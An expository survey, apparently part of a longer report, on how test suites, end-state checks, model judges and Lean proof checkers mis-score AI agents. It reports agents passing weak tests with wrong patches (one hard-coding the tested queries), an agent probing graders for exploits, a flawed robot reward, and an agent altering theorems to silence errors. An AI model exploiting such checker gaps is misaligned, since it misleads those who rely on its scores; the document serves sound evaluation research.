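OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro. In May 2026 Datacurve compared that benchmark with its own, DeepSWE. It drew 30 random tasks from each, had ten model configurations attempt every task three times, and used a language model to judge whether the patches solved the problem. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that the tests in SWE-bench Pro rejected correct patches 24% of the time and accepted wrong ones 8.5% of the time, compared with 1.1% and 0.3% for DeepSWE. Datacurve had a stake in the result, and it relied on a model to decide which patches were correct. Even Rajan's lower bound for wrong patches on DeepSWE is higher than 0.3%, although the two audits looked at different attempts.

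OpenAI then audited SWE-bench Pro and published the results in July 2026 as *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter first flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. AI agents under human supervision found 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Software engineers, five to a task, found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

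The best models were already passing 80.3% of the tasks by then. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model with that score must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of these have weak tests, and the engineers named low coverage as the most common fault for 9.4% of the benchmark. In other cases the model may have guessed or remembered what the tests required.

Dan and colleagues' overhaul includes a task with a small unstated requirement. The task involves reporting the name of a Mac application, and the instructions say to use the name of the application's directory if no other name is available. Two of the four agent setups did so and reported "Sample.app". The test expected "Sample" because the reference patch removes the ending, a step the instructions don't mention. Of the 731 tasks, 141 had an unstated requirement as their main defect, and 34 had insufficient tests.

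### Strengthening a suite without narrowing it

The obvious remedy for weak tests is to add more, but a new test can itself be wrong or narrow. Yao and colleagues describe the danger with three sets. Let *T* be the behaviour that the tests check, *P* the behaviour that the instructions require, and *G* the behaviour of the reference patch. In a well-made task,

*T* ⊆ *P* ⊆ *G*.

The tests check part of what the instructions require, so a wrong patch can pass if it violates only requirements they don't check. The reference patch meets every requirement and also makes some incidental choices, such as the wording of an error message. A narrow test checks one of these choices even though the instructions don't require it.

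A model that writes tests from the instructions alone should stay within *P*, but it may get the expected result wrong. If it writes them by looking for differences from the reference patch, the expected results match working code, but some tests will check incidental choices in that patch. TestJack therefore combines the two methods. One model reads the instructions and the submitted patch, looks for requirements the patch may violate, and writes a test for each. A test counts only if the reference patch passes it and the submission fails it. A second model then checks that the instructions require the tested behaviour, without relying on the reference patch.

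This takes a long agent session for every submission. A cheaper version audits a random sample and reruns the resulting tests on all other submissions for the same task. On three of the five benchmarks, it found 72.4% of the wrong patches at 15.4% of the cost.

**Mutation tests** start from a correct solution and damage it on purpose, to see whether the suite notices. A correct median function looks like this:

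```python
def median(xs):
    s = sorted(xs)
    n = len(s)
    if n % 2 == 1:
        return s[n // 2]
    return (s[n // 2 - 1] + s[n // 2]) / 2
```

Removing the sorting makes the first of the three original tests fail, because the function returns 1 instead of 2. Changing the plus sign to a minus makes the third test fail, because the function returns 0 instead of 4. But all three tests still pass when the last line is replaced with `return s[n // 2]`. This surviving mutant behaves exactly like the subject's wrong submission, and it shows that the suite needs a test using a list with two different middle values. A mutant can also survive when the tests have no gap. Changing `n % 2 == 1` to `n % 2 != 0` doesn't affect the results, so no test can detect it, and someone has to recognise that the two versions are equivalent.

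Yu and colleagues had a model write the mutants, which were meant to be plausible but subtly wrong variants of the reference patch. Three models then voted on which mutants were equivalent to it. The system added a test whenever a wrong mutant passed, and loosened the responsible test whenever an equivalent one failed. Newly generated tests alone exposed at least one wrong patch on 190 of the 500 tasks. Adding tests for lines that no test had executed raised this only to 198, while adding mutation raised it to 251. Each strengthened task cost $4.98.

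Despite these precautions, the authors found by manual inspection that 53 of the 500 tasks had new tests tied to details of the reference patch, and they corrected those tests. They describe the 53 tasks as a false-negative rate of 10.6%, but *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that this is the share of tasks with a faulty new test, not the share of correct patches that the tests would reject.

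Mutation also works on checkers that read results instead of running code. Rajan took the reference outputs for 40 scientific tasks, corrupted them by scaling, shuffling or deleting values, and ran the 780 corrupted versions through the tasks' own graders. This procedure needed no language model. Five of the 40 graders accepted outputs they should have rejected. One checked only the number of rows and the minimum value in each table, so it accepted tables in which every location was missing. An AI agent told to find ways past the graders had finished four of these five tasks and scored zero on all four, so the mutations exposed gaps that the agent had missed.

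**Property-based tests** don't need a list of expected results. The test's author states a rule that every correct answer must obey, and a program checks the rule on hundreds of random inputs. For example, if every number in a list changes sign, the median should change sign too. The subject's wrong function returns 3 for 1, 2, 3, 4, and −2 for −1, −2, −3, −4. These results break the rule, so the test catches the error without anyone working out a median. Substituting a proposed solution into a quadratic equation is the same kind of check.

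One rule is rarely enough. For example, a function that always returns 0 also obeys the rule about signs. A second rule requires at least half the values to be no larger than the result and at least half to be no smaller. This rule catches that function, but the subject's wrong submission satisfies it. Running the tests takes almost no effort, and most of the work is finding a set of rules that few wrong programs can satisfy. Such rules are easier to find for sorting or arithmetic than for a change to a website's login page.

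**Comparing two implementations** avoids the search for rules if a trusted solution exists. The checker runs both programs on the same random inputs and compares their outputs. For the median, the trusted solution could be Python's own `statistics.median`. For a task that asks for a fast algorithm, the scientist can often write a slow, simple program that is easier to get right. The method inherits any mistake in the trusted program. It also flags every difference as a potential error, even when the task allows either behavior, which is why Wang and colleagues could not decide about so many of their patches.

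Models write most of these additional tests, and Rajan measured how often such tests are defective. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote tests to block the wrong patches the attacker had found. Of the 105 that gave a clear result on the reference patch, 65 (61.9%) failed, so they would have rejected the correct fix. One test expected a function that encodes HTML to decode it, and another tried to import a class from the wrong place. Rajan also cites *SWEPatchTest* (2026), which found that only 9.21% of model-written suites both accepted the correct patches and rejected the incorrect ones.

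Running each new test on the reference patch removes tests that reject the correct fix, but not tests that pass on everything. Rajan had a model judge decide whether each test would reject the wrong patch it targeted, then ran the tests to check. Of the judge's 61 yes answers that execution could check, 31 were right. In one run the judge reported that seven of eight tasks had been repaired, but execution confirmed only one. Running every new test on the wrong patch as well as the reference catches tests that pass on both. With both checks in place, Rajan's later pipeline produced working tests for 290 of 324 wrong patches found in an agent's training data.

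To repair a narrow test, someone has to notice what the instructions leave out. Dan and colleagues hired 23 engineers, who spent 404 hours on 200 flagged tasks, or about two hours per task. When a test depended on unstated behaviour, the engineers added that behaviour to the instructions. If that would have given the solution away, they discarded the task. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference patch, then wrote a solution from the new instructions. The team kept the change only if that solution passed. Across the project, the team repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89.

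The engineers discarded the tasks they found with weak test suites instead of writing new tests for them, but they evidently missed some. Rajan tried to pass the tests with wrong patches on 100 tasks from the revised benchmark and succeeded on 23. One of these patches was supposed to rewrite database queries but consisted of a table of the 16 queries in the tests.

### Working code that a maintainer would reject

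Even a perfect test suite covers only what the code does when it runs. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, has twice compared test results with the judgment of people reading the code. In its *Research Update* (2025), an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects and passed the developers' tests in 38% of runs. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its patches and found none that the projects could have accepted without changes.

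Only four of those 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, two were hard to read or maintain, and one did not do what the task required. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make these four acceptable, compared with the 1.3 hours on average that developers had spent on the original tasks. Four patches are too few for the percentages to mean much, but the list of defects is informative because the tests could have caught only the failure to do what the task required.

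METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports a larger comparison, in which four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 SWE-bench Verified tasks without knowing who or what wrote them. Maintainers can be strict or inconsistent, so METR also gave them human patches that the projects had accepted years before. They approved 68% of those, and METR scored each model's approval rate as a percentage of that baseline. On that scale, maintainer approval was 24 percentage points lower than the test results, and about half of the passing patches would not have been accepted.

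Some of the rejected patches failed to fix the issue or broke other code. Better tests might have caught these. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. The maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a wrongly rejected patch for only one issue. That suggests narrow tests are less common than OpenAI's audit implies, but the sample covers three projects and is too small to settle the question.

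METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work. They had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor normally revises a patch after review, and the newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 2025. Better instructions might have prevented many of the problems. Whether the problems count as failures depends on the task. If a model was asked only to fix a bug, a working fix is enough, even if the code is ugly.

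A score function can cover some of these qualities if the instructions ask for them. Programs called linters check formatting and naming, and a mutation test can measure whether a subject's tests for its own code would catch a mistake. A reader still has to judge whether the documentation explains the code and whether another developer could safely change it later.

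## Checking the end state of an environment or simulator

A test suite needs a program to run, but when the task is to change a booking or drive a robot across a bridge, the subject submits no program. An end-state check instead tests the state in which the subject leaves the database or the robot. The score function first resets the environment to a known starting state, so that nothing from an earlier attempt remains. The subject then acts, usually by calling software tools or by clicking and typing. When the subject stops or runs out of steps, the score function reads the resulting state and tests conditions on it, regardless of what the subject says it has done.

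Suppose an airline's database holds booking R17 for 12 May, and the task is to move it to 14 May. The obvious condition is this:

```python
after["bookings"]["R17"]["date"] == "2026-05-14"
```

It accepts a subject that moved every booking in the database to 14 May, or one that cancelled another passenger's booking to free a seat. A better score function builds the state that should exist and compares everything:

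```python
def score(before, after):
    expected = deepcopy(before)
    expected["bookings"]["R17"]["date"] = "2026-05-14"
    return 1.0 if after == expected else 0.0
```

Here `before` is a copy of the database made just after the reset. The subject now fails the task if it makes any other change or does nothing.

The comparison is strict, so if the database stores the time of each change, `after` will never equal `expected` unless the score function ignores that field. Moving a passenger may also change the number of free seats on two flights, and the expected state has to include this. A safe way to get such details right is to carry out the correct actions on a fresh copy of the database and store the result. But if two flights leave on 14 May and the instructions don't specify which to choose, there are two correct end states, and a checker that stores only one will reject the other.

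### Databases and desktops

Many test environments do little more than record what the subject did to them. If an agent (a model that acts through tools) refunds an order, the database stores the word "refunded" and no money moves. AppWorld is one such environment. *ProST* (2025) describes it as an imitation of nine everyday applications, including Gmail and Venmo, with 750 tasks. To pass a task, the agent must leave the database in a state that satisfies several handwritten assertions.

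*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tests customer-service agents. Its airline database contains 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. According to *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026), the benchmark's database check requires the final state to match the expected state strictly, much like the second booking check above.

The telecom part of τ²-bench is closer to what a scientist model would need, because a program generates its tasks. Barres and colleagues used it to combine small problems into 2,285 tasks. Each problem consists of three kinds of function. For example, a set-up function turns on airplane mode on a simulated phone, a solution function turns it off, and an assertion function tests whether the phone has service. For each task, software confirms that the assertions hold after the full solution and that the task remains unsolved until then, much like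 running a test suite on both the repaired and the untouched code. Only the assertions determine the score in this domain, so an agent that restored the connection and also changed the customer's plan would pass unless an assertion covered the plan.

XLANG Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) applies end-state checks to much longer tasks. Its 108 tasks take a person a median of about 1.6 hours, on a real desktop connected to 31 self-hosted websites. The tasks average 27.25 checkpoints each, and the score function tests them all on the final state, so the agent can do the work in any order. The best agent in the June 2026 results, based on Claude Opus 4.8, earned 54.8% of the available credit but fully completed only 20.6% of the tasks. Some checkpoints still need a model judge, for instance to decide whether an email suits its context. These make up 11.53% of the total score and at most half of any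 one task's score.

Comparing the entire state before and after a task is impractical on a desktop because the operating system itself keeps writing files, so someone has to anticipate each harmful side effect and write a condition for it. *OSWorld 2.0* has such conditions for some tasks. In one case, an agent uploaded a project to a code-hosting site along with a secret key. In another, an agent with about 398 MB of free disk space downloaded 372 MB of audio and filled the disk.

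Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, measured how often checks of this type reject correct work. They reviewed 150 attempts that five benchmarks had scored as failures. Two models judged every attempt, and two groups of people judged 104, including all those on which the models disagreed. In the original OSWorld, the checks had wrongly rejected 8 of the 57 attempts reviewed, mostly because the agent found a valid solution that the checker did not allow for. Two more failures came from broken tasks. One required the battery percentage on a virtual machine that had no battery information, and such a case should count as "no verdict".

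WorkArena, which checks particular fields in business records, had no wrong rejections among 24 failures. A field in a record can vary less than a file on a desktop, which may explain the difference. But the sample is small. If a tenth of WorkArena's failures were wrong rejections, a sample of 24 would still contain none about 8% of the time. Dong and colleagues did not audit passes, so they report no false positive rate.

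### Simulators that compute the outcome

A physics engine calculates how objects move and collide, so if a robot pushes a box, the engine works out where the box ends up. A chess program similarly determines whether a position is checkmate. A network range, an isolated network for practising cyberattacks, runs real software, so an attack succeeds only if it works against that software. The check can be whether the subject obtained a secret string stored on the target machine. With such simulators, a scientist can set tasks that it doesn't know how to solve, though it still has to define success correctly.

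In *OMNI-EPIC*, Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024) had a model write both the simulated world and the test of success. Jeff Clune, one of ACD's authors, also worked on this system, and its discovery loop is similar to ACD's. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus wrote each task as Python code for a physics engine, including a `get_success` function. A simulated wheeled robot learned each task by trial and error.

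Fifty people watched videos of the robot and judged whether it had succeeded. They agreed with the success function 72.7% of the time. That figure does not separate false positives from false negatives, or the function's mistakes from the raters'. But the published code contains some clear errors. In one task, the robot has to push a cube into a target zone with a radius of 3 metres. The success function returns a pass if a value called `cube_distance_to_target_zone` is smaller than that radius. Despite its name, this value is the distance from the robot to the zone, because the helper function that computes it always measures from the robot. The robot can therefore pass by driving into the zone without moving the cube, and it fails if it pushes the cube in but stays outside itself. An almost identical task from the same run measures the correct distance, but only to the centre of the cube.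 Its description requires the whole cube to be inside the zone, yet a cube with nearly half its width outside would pass.

In another task, the robot must push a box against a wall, climb onto it and jump on top of the wall. The success function accepts any contact between the robot and the wall, so bumping into the side of the wall is enough to pass. A third task is to sort building debris into bins. The code creates the bins as solid blocks that nothing can go into, and it counts a piece of debris as delivered when it touches the right block.

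Faldor and colleagues argue that the success function is less open to reward hacking than the reward function because the robot trains only on the reward function. This separation didn't help in the cube task because the reward function contains the same error. It gives a bonus whenever the robot is inside the zone, so it trained the robot towards the behaviour that the success function wrongly accepts.

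The physics engine didn't cause the errors in any of these examples, and they would be easy to find because a program can place objects anywhere in a simulator. The cube task's function should return a fail when the robot is in the zone and the cube is outside it, and a pass when the two are swapped, but it gets both wrong.

### Rebuilding a website so that a program can check it

A scientist model can write an end-state check only if the check's code can read the state. On a live website, the database belongs to someone else, and letting an agent practise there could affect other users. *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (Chae, Park and Ritter, 2026) describes VeriEnv, which builds working copies of websites instead. It gives screenshots of a site to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which writes the pages, the database, a reset script and a Python library for querying the database.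 GPT-5.2 then uses the copy through a browser and repairs the faults it finds. Building each site and generating its tasks took an average of 83.5 minutes and $3.60. The project produced 149 sites and 7,400 tasks.

Each task comes with a validation program. One task on a copy of an apartment-listing site asks for the name and minimum monthly price of the cheapest listing in Columbus, Ohio. The validation program runs that search through the Python library:

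```python
res = client.search_listings(q='Columbus, OH', sort='price_asc', limit=1)
```

If the search works, the task is possible, and the result becomes the reference answer. The checker then requires the subject's answer to include "Reed-Hill Apartments". The reference comes from the database, so the scientist's beliefs about apartments in Columbus don't affect it. If two listings tie for the lowest price, the checker could still reject a correct answer, because the program stores only one listing.

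Four graduate students reviewed a small sample of tasks, two to each set of 15. They judged that 90% of the tasks could be done as described, but that the checker gave the right verdict on only 76%. The most common cause of wrong verdicts was that the copies fill their databases with random data and some resets did not restore the same data, so the stored answer no longer matched the site. Rerunning the validation program exposes this fault and supplies a new answer. Chae and colleagues call their checks a reliable foundation because the verdicts are rule-based and reproducible, but a checker that is wrong on about a quarter of its tasks needs repair before anyone uses it to record capabilities.

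### Checking which evidence the subject opened

Some tasks leave the environment unchanged. For example, if an agent is asked whether a company ever wrote a report on an outage, the database is the same whether the agent searches carefully or guesses. *GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) therefore scores the log of the agent's searches and document requests as well as its answer. A file for each question lists the places the agent must search, the documents it may use and the latest date those documents may have. Software drafts these requirements by observing an agent at work, and a person corrects them.

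Flynt tested GroundEval on an invented company with 72 people and 22,530 events in nine systems, such as email and Slack. One question was whether a certain page had been created on a certain day. It had, but the agent answered that the page did not exist, without ever opening it. Two model judges gave this response 0.9 and 0.85. GroundEval gave it 0 for the answer and 0.273 for the search. The search counts for 70% on questions of this type, so the combined score was 0.191.

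The paper's abstract contrasts the judges' scores with a GroundEval score of 0.000, but that score is for the answer alone. The judges had neither the log nor a reference answer. Comparing the answer with the reference would have caught the error without any log. All three of Flynt's worked examples involve wrong answers, so none shows a right answer that the agent had no evidence for, which is where this method is most needed.

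The overall results are a better argument. On questions about whether something had happened, the agent's answers scored higher without access to documents (0.487) than with it (0.359). The agent can evidently earn many points on such questions by guessing, so a correct answer is weak evidence that it read the documents. A log can also show that the agent read something forbidden, which leaves no trace in the final state. In one example, the agent was asked what a human-resources employee could have known, and it opened meeting transcripts that the employee had no right to see.

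A log shows that the agent opened a document, but not that it used what it read. It also leaves out any evidence the agent was given in its instructions.

### One wrong number in 38 documents

Office work often produces a spreadsheet, a memo or a slide deck, which is harder to check than a database field. In *Who Grades the Graders?*, Shi, Sharma and colleagues (2026) at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, examined checkers for this kind of work. They studied 38 tasks from Scale AI's own collection of professional office work, as well as tasks from OSWorld 2.0.

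They found two faults in the OSWorld 2.0 checkers, one of which was all-or-nothing grading. In task 010, the agent has to read emails, find an approval letter among decoys and compile a checklist across ten files. The checker makes a single comparison with a reference file and returns 0 or 1. A leading model scored 0 and two weaker models scored 1. The stronger model may have made a real mistake, so that ranking alone doesn't prove the checker wrong. The criticism also doesn't fit the benchmark as a whole, which averages more than 27 checkpoints per task. But when a checker returns only 0 or 1, a 0 doesn't show how much of a long task the agent completed.

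The other fault was that the checks rejected valid alternatives. In Task 018, the agent has to schedule a meeting using email and a calendar. According to Shi and colleagues, an agent that does this by a slightly different route, or with a small difference in formatting or timing, scores zero, the same as an agent that never tried. Whether a small difference in timing is harmless depends on what the instructions require.

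The study found that checkers can accept seriously flawed work. Scale AI had coding models write 603 checkers, all of which gave the reference answer a full score of 1.0. The researchers then changed the most important number in the finished work for each of 38 tasks, an error that would make a real document useless. None of the 38 checkers failed the corrupted version, and 25 still gave it 1.0. The other 13 had an item that caught the error, but averaging it with the other items reduced the total score by only 0.4% to 10.7%.

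It is easy to see how averaging does this. If a financial memo has 20 equally weighted items and only the headline profit is wrong, the memo still scores 0.95. Shi and colleagues recommend combining the average with hard gates, which are conditions that must hold for the work to count at all:

score = *g* × (*w*₁*s*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*s*ₙ)

Each *s* is the score for one item, and the weights *w* add up to 1. The gate *g* is 1 if all the essential facts are correct and 0 otherwise. The memo with the wrong profit now scores 0, while a memo with the right profit and a missing page number loses only a little. A record of capabilities needs a yes or no, so the gate matters more there than the partial credit.

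A model judge was not a safe replacement. Scale AI's own judge scored three identical copies of an output 0.0, 0.125 and 0.175, whereas the program gave all three the same score. The judge also gave only 0.5 to a financial memo known to be perfect. It had received the memo's text and tables, extracted by software, but not its charts, yet it marked the items about the charts as correct while writing that it could not verify them. When a vision model also processed the charts, the memo's score rose to 0.98, and the improved judge detected a bar that showed a loss as a gain.

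Shi and colleagues therefore propose that professionals write the criteria, programs check every criterion that code can decide, and a judge handle the rest after a person has confirmed that the judge receives the complete document. Every new checker must pass a mutation test before use. When programs and the judge scored the same outputs, they agreed on 99.5% of the items that the judge had passed, but this figure does not measure agreement on the items it had failed.

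They also advise recomputing results from the submitted work instead of comparing the work with a reference file. One task required a cleaned dataset, presented as a spreadsheet, a report and slides. Copying the reference values would have earned a high score without any cleaning, and the same figures earned credit in all three documents. Some weak checkers gave more than 80% to a blank template or an unedited original. Running each checker on the untouched starting files would expose these checkers. These remedies are sensible, but the study does not report how many of the 38 corrupted documents the improved checkers would reject.

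### Where the simulator differs from the world

Even a perfect end-state check shows only that the subject succeeded in that environment. A robot that crosses a simulated bridge may slip on a real one, because physics engines approximate friction and contact. The simulator can also cause a failure, as with the bins that were solid blocks.

OSWorld 2.0 deliberately hosts its own websites to avoid the layout changes and bot blocking that an agent would meet on the real web. Using live sites makes the test more realistic but less dependable. In the audit by Dong and colleagues, 5 of 23 recorded failures on AssistantBench, a benchmark that uses the open web, came from tasks broken by problems such as dead search engines and tests meant to keep out bots.

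VeriEnv's copies also differ unintentionally from the original websites. The search function worked in only 81% of the reviewers' checks. Training on the copies still raised a small model's success rate on WebArena-Lite, a benchmark of other websites, from 7.88% to 13.94%. But those websites are also reproductions, so this result does not show how the model would perform on the live web.

One way to measure the gap between the test environment and the real setting is to repeat a sample of tasks in the real setting, where that is safe. Without such a comparison, an entry in the record should name the environment. For example, the check supports "can change a booking in the τ²-bench airline database" but not the broader claim "can handle airline bookings".

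### When a model plays the customer

Customer-service tasks need a customer, and in most tests a language model plays that part. A program still checks the database at the end, but the result depends on what the simulated customer said. If the customer is supposed to ask for 14 May but asks for 15 May, the agent fails the check even though it made the requested change. Simulated customers can also err in the agent's favor, since one who volunteers every detail at the start makes the task easier than a real customer would.

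Barres and colleagues had people review conversations in which GPT-4.1 played the customer. The reviewers found customer errors in 47% of the airline conversations and 40% of the retail ones, and errors serious enough to prevent success in 13% and 12%. In the telecom domain, 16% of conversations had customer errors and 6% had errors serious enough to prevent success. The simulated customer in that domain operates a simulated phone, and the phone's state limits what the customer can do and report.

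Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, replaced the simulated customer with 451 people on 165 tasks from τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. The same agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% of the time with simulated customers. Most of the general-purpose models they tested as customers made the agent look better than people did. They tended to give more information at once and complain less than people did, and stronger models were not reliably more realistic.

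The participants also disagreed with the database check. They considered 70.6% of the attempts that failed the check to be successful, and a third of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. The check may still have been right in some of these cases, because a customer cannot see the database and may believe an agent that wrongly reports a change. But Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that earlier audits found faults in the benchmark's tasks and scoring, so the check probably failed some attempts wrongly.

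Using a simulated customer can mean that one model again fills every role. In a run on OSWorld 2.0, *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) used the same model, qwen3.7-plus, as the agent, the simulated user and the judge for the parts of the score that need one. If a task requires only a few facts from the customer, a program can supply them from a fixed list. If it requires a real conversation, the score function can at least check any dates, names and amounts the simulated customer gave against the customer's instructions, and record "no verdict" if they differ.

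## Proof checkers and formal specifications

Test suites and end-state checks cover only the cases that someone runs. A mathematical proof can cover infinitely many cases at once, and a program can check it if its author writes it in a formal language. A proof assistant is software for writing and checking such proofs. The proof assistant in most of the work below is Lean. Here is a complete Lean theorem, which states that the sum of two even integers is even:

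```lean
theorem sum_even (a b : ℤ) (ha : ∃ r, a = 2 * r) (hb : ∃ s, b = 2 * s) :
    ∃ t, a + b = 2 * t := by
  obtain ⟨r, hr⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨s, hs⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨r + s, by omega⟩
```

Everything before `:=` is the statement. It introduces two integers, assumes that each is twice some integer, and concludes that their sum is too. The rest is the proof, which names the two halves r and s, gives r + s as half of the sum, and uses `omega`, an automatic procedure, for the remaining arithmetic.

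Lean turns this into one long expression containing every logical step, which a small part of Lean called the kernel checks against fixed rules. `omega` is complicated, but nobody has to trust it, because the kernel would reject a faulty step. *Lean*, Subramanian's (2026) notes to an MIT lecture, describes this design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs. It makes no difference whether a person or a model wrote the proof, or how long it is. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic found with the company's Claude model in November 2026. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, far more than anyone could read, and the organisation that develops Lean confirmed it with the checker a day after the announcement.

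A score function built on Lean needs no reference proof, so a scientist model can set theorems that it cannot prove itself. If the formal statement is right, a false positive is very unlikely. A failure is harder to interpret, because a subject that finds the right argument but makes errors writing it in Lean also scores 0.

### Certificates and verified programs

Some solvers produce evidence that a much simpler program can check. A SAT solver, for example, decides whether a set of yes-or-no conditions can all hold together. If they can, it outputs values that satisfy them, and checking those is easy. If they cannot, it can output a derivation of a contradiction. Take these four conditions:

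- x or y
- not x, or y
- x, or not y
- not x, or not y

The conditions "x or y" and "not x, or y" together force y to be true, whatever x is. The conditions "x, or not y" and "not x, or not y" force y to be false. These two steps certify that no solution to all four conditions exists, and a checker only has to confirm that each step follows. A scientist could use this for timetabling tasks by requiring a test subject that claims no timetable is possible to submit the derivation.

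Lean can also check proofs that a program meets its specification, a formal description of what the program should do. In the talk *Lean*, de Moura (2026), the language's chief architect, reports that a general-purpose AI converted the compression library zlib from C to Lean, passed the library's test suite, and then proved the code correct for every possible input, which no test suite could establish.

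### Theorems with contradictory assumptions

The kernel checks the proof of the statement it receives, and the statement may not be the intended one. Suppose the task is: "Let x be less than 3 or greater than 5. Prove that (x − 3)(x − 5) is positive." This is true, since both factors are negative below 3 and both are positive above 5. A careless translation lists the two conditions as separate assumptions:

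```lean
theorem outside (x : ℝ) (h₁ : x < 3) (h₂ : 5 < x) :
    0 < (x - 3) * (x - 5) := by linarith
```

In Lean, separate assumptions must all hold, and no number is both less than 3 and greater than 5. The procedure `linarith` finds this contradiction, from which any conclusion follows. The proof doesn't use the product, and it would also work if the conclusion were x = 1000. The kernel is correct to accept it, because a theorem is true when no number satisfies its assumptions. This one-word proof is therefore no evidence that the subject who submits it can do the algebra. The correct assumption is `x < 3 ∨ 5 < x`, where `∨` means "or".

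The same thing happened in CombiBench, a set of 100 combinatorics problems. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a problem about an infinite repeating word with a minimal period N, the shortest nonzero shift that leaves the word unchanged. The formal version assumed that no number smaller than N was a period, but zero is smaller than N, and a shift by zero leaves every word unchanged. The assumptions contradicted each other, so the statement had a trivial proof until the benchmark's makers corrected it.

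A score function can guard against this by requiring an example that satisfies all the assumptions. The example x = 0 works for the corrected version of `outside`. The faulty version has no such example, so the scientist would discover the mistake before any subject attempted the task.

### Defects in published benchmarks

Ammanamanchi and colleagues audited five widely used Lean benchmarks: miniF2F, ProofNet, FormalMath, CombiBench and ProverBench. Several exist in competing versions, so the audit covered 13 variants with about 10,000 problems in total. Automatic checkers produced 4,833 findings, many of them only warnings. For example, the division checker reports every division whose divisor it cannot prove is nonzero. On ProverBench, a model reviewed the warnings and removed 35% of them without removing any confirmed error.

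In 398 cases the checkers proved that something was wrong, for example by finding a counterexample. One faulty problem can appear in several variants, so this count is not an error rate. ProverBench accounts for 208 of the 398, and the axiom checker flagged 199 items there. Lean accepts axioms without proof, so if a benchmark states a problem as an axiom, a subject can "prove" the problem by citing the axiom.

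Many of the other findings concern Lean's arithmetic. Natural numbers cannot be negative, so Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0 for them. It also defines 2/0 as 0. One FormalMath problem compares the set of numbers a² + 1 with the set of numbers b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive whole numbers. The sets are {2, 5, 10, …} and {1, 2, 5, 10, …}, so the second contains the first. In the formal version, b² − 4b is 0 for b = 1, 2 and 3. The second set becomes {5, 10, 17, …}, which no longer contains the first because it lacks 2, so the theorem is false.

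Such a fault lowers scores, because no subject can prove a false statement. Ammanamanchi and colleagues took 20 problems with proven faults, corrected them by hand, and ran two small proving models on both versions. Neither model solved any of the original problems, but DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved three of the corrected ones and Kimina-Prover-8B solved two.

Other faults raise scores. A problem from the 1983 International Mathematical Olympiad asks for a proof of an inequality and for the cases where the two sides are equal, but several versions of miniF2F ask only for the inequality. The audit also tested provers on ProofNet and on a version in which people had repaired weakened statements, and pass rates were lower on the repaired version. Faults that raise scores and faults that lower them can partly cancel out in a benchmark's average, but not in a list of discovered capabilities, where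 each task has its own entry.

False statements are easier to detect than weakened ones. The score function can allow the subject to prove either the statement or its negation, and a proof of the negation shows that the task was faulty. A weakened statement is true, so proving it doesn't expose the fault. Sometimes the only sign is a surprisingly short proof. Ammanamanchi and colleagues cite Aristotle, a proving system from Harmonic, which solved a formal version of a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The proof was trivial, which revealed that the formal version was weaker than what Erdős had meant.

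### Translating a task into a formal statement

A scientist model that proposes a theorem in English must also write the formal statement, and something has to check that they match. If the Lean statement compiles, that shows only that it is well formed. Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3. The statement compiles but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

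Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, measured how often models correctly translated 227 statements from four university textbooks. A translation passed if it compiled and two models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both gave it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness. On a random sample of 59 cases, this test agreed with the majority of three human reviewers 91.5% of the time. When it erred, it was more likely to reject a faithful translation than to accept a wrong one.

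In a single attempt, specialised translation models passed the faithfulness test on 10.1% to 13.8% of the statements. An agent based on GPT-5.2, which could search Lean's library and read its error messages, produced code that compiled for 87.2% of the statements, but only 57.7% passed. People reviewed all 67 translations that compiled but failed the test, and confirmed that 54 were wrong. The error messages accounted for most of the agent's gain in compilation, but nearly half of the additional translations that compiled failed the faithfulness test. An agent can remove an error message by changing the theorem, and a scientist that revises its tasks until the code runs can go wrong in the same way.

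With GPT-5.2 as the judge, the newer models GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each passed on 83% of the statements in a single attempt, compared with 21% for GPT-5.2. A further review classed only 4 of their 54 rejected translations as real errors, though Opus 5.5 was one of the two reviewers and so partly graded its own work. Lean provided independent evidence that the judge was inconsistent by proving that nine pairs of translations with different grades were equivalent. For textbook mathematics at this level, the judge now seems to make more mistakes than the best translators.

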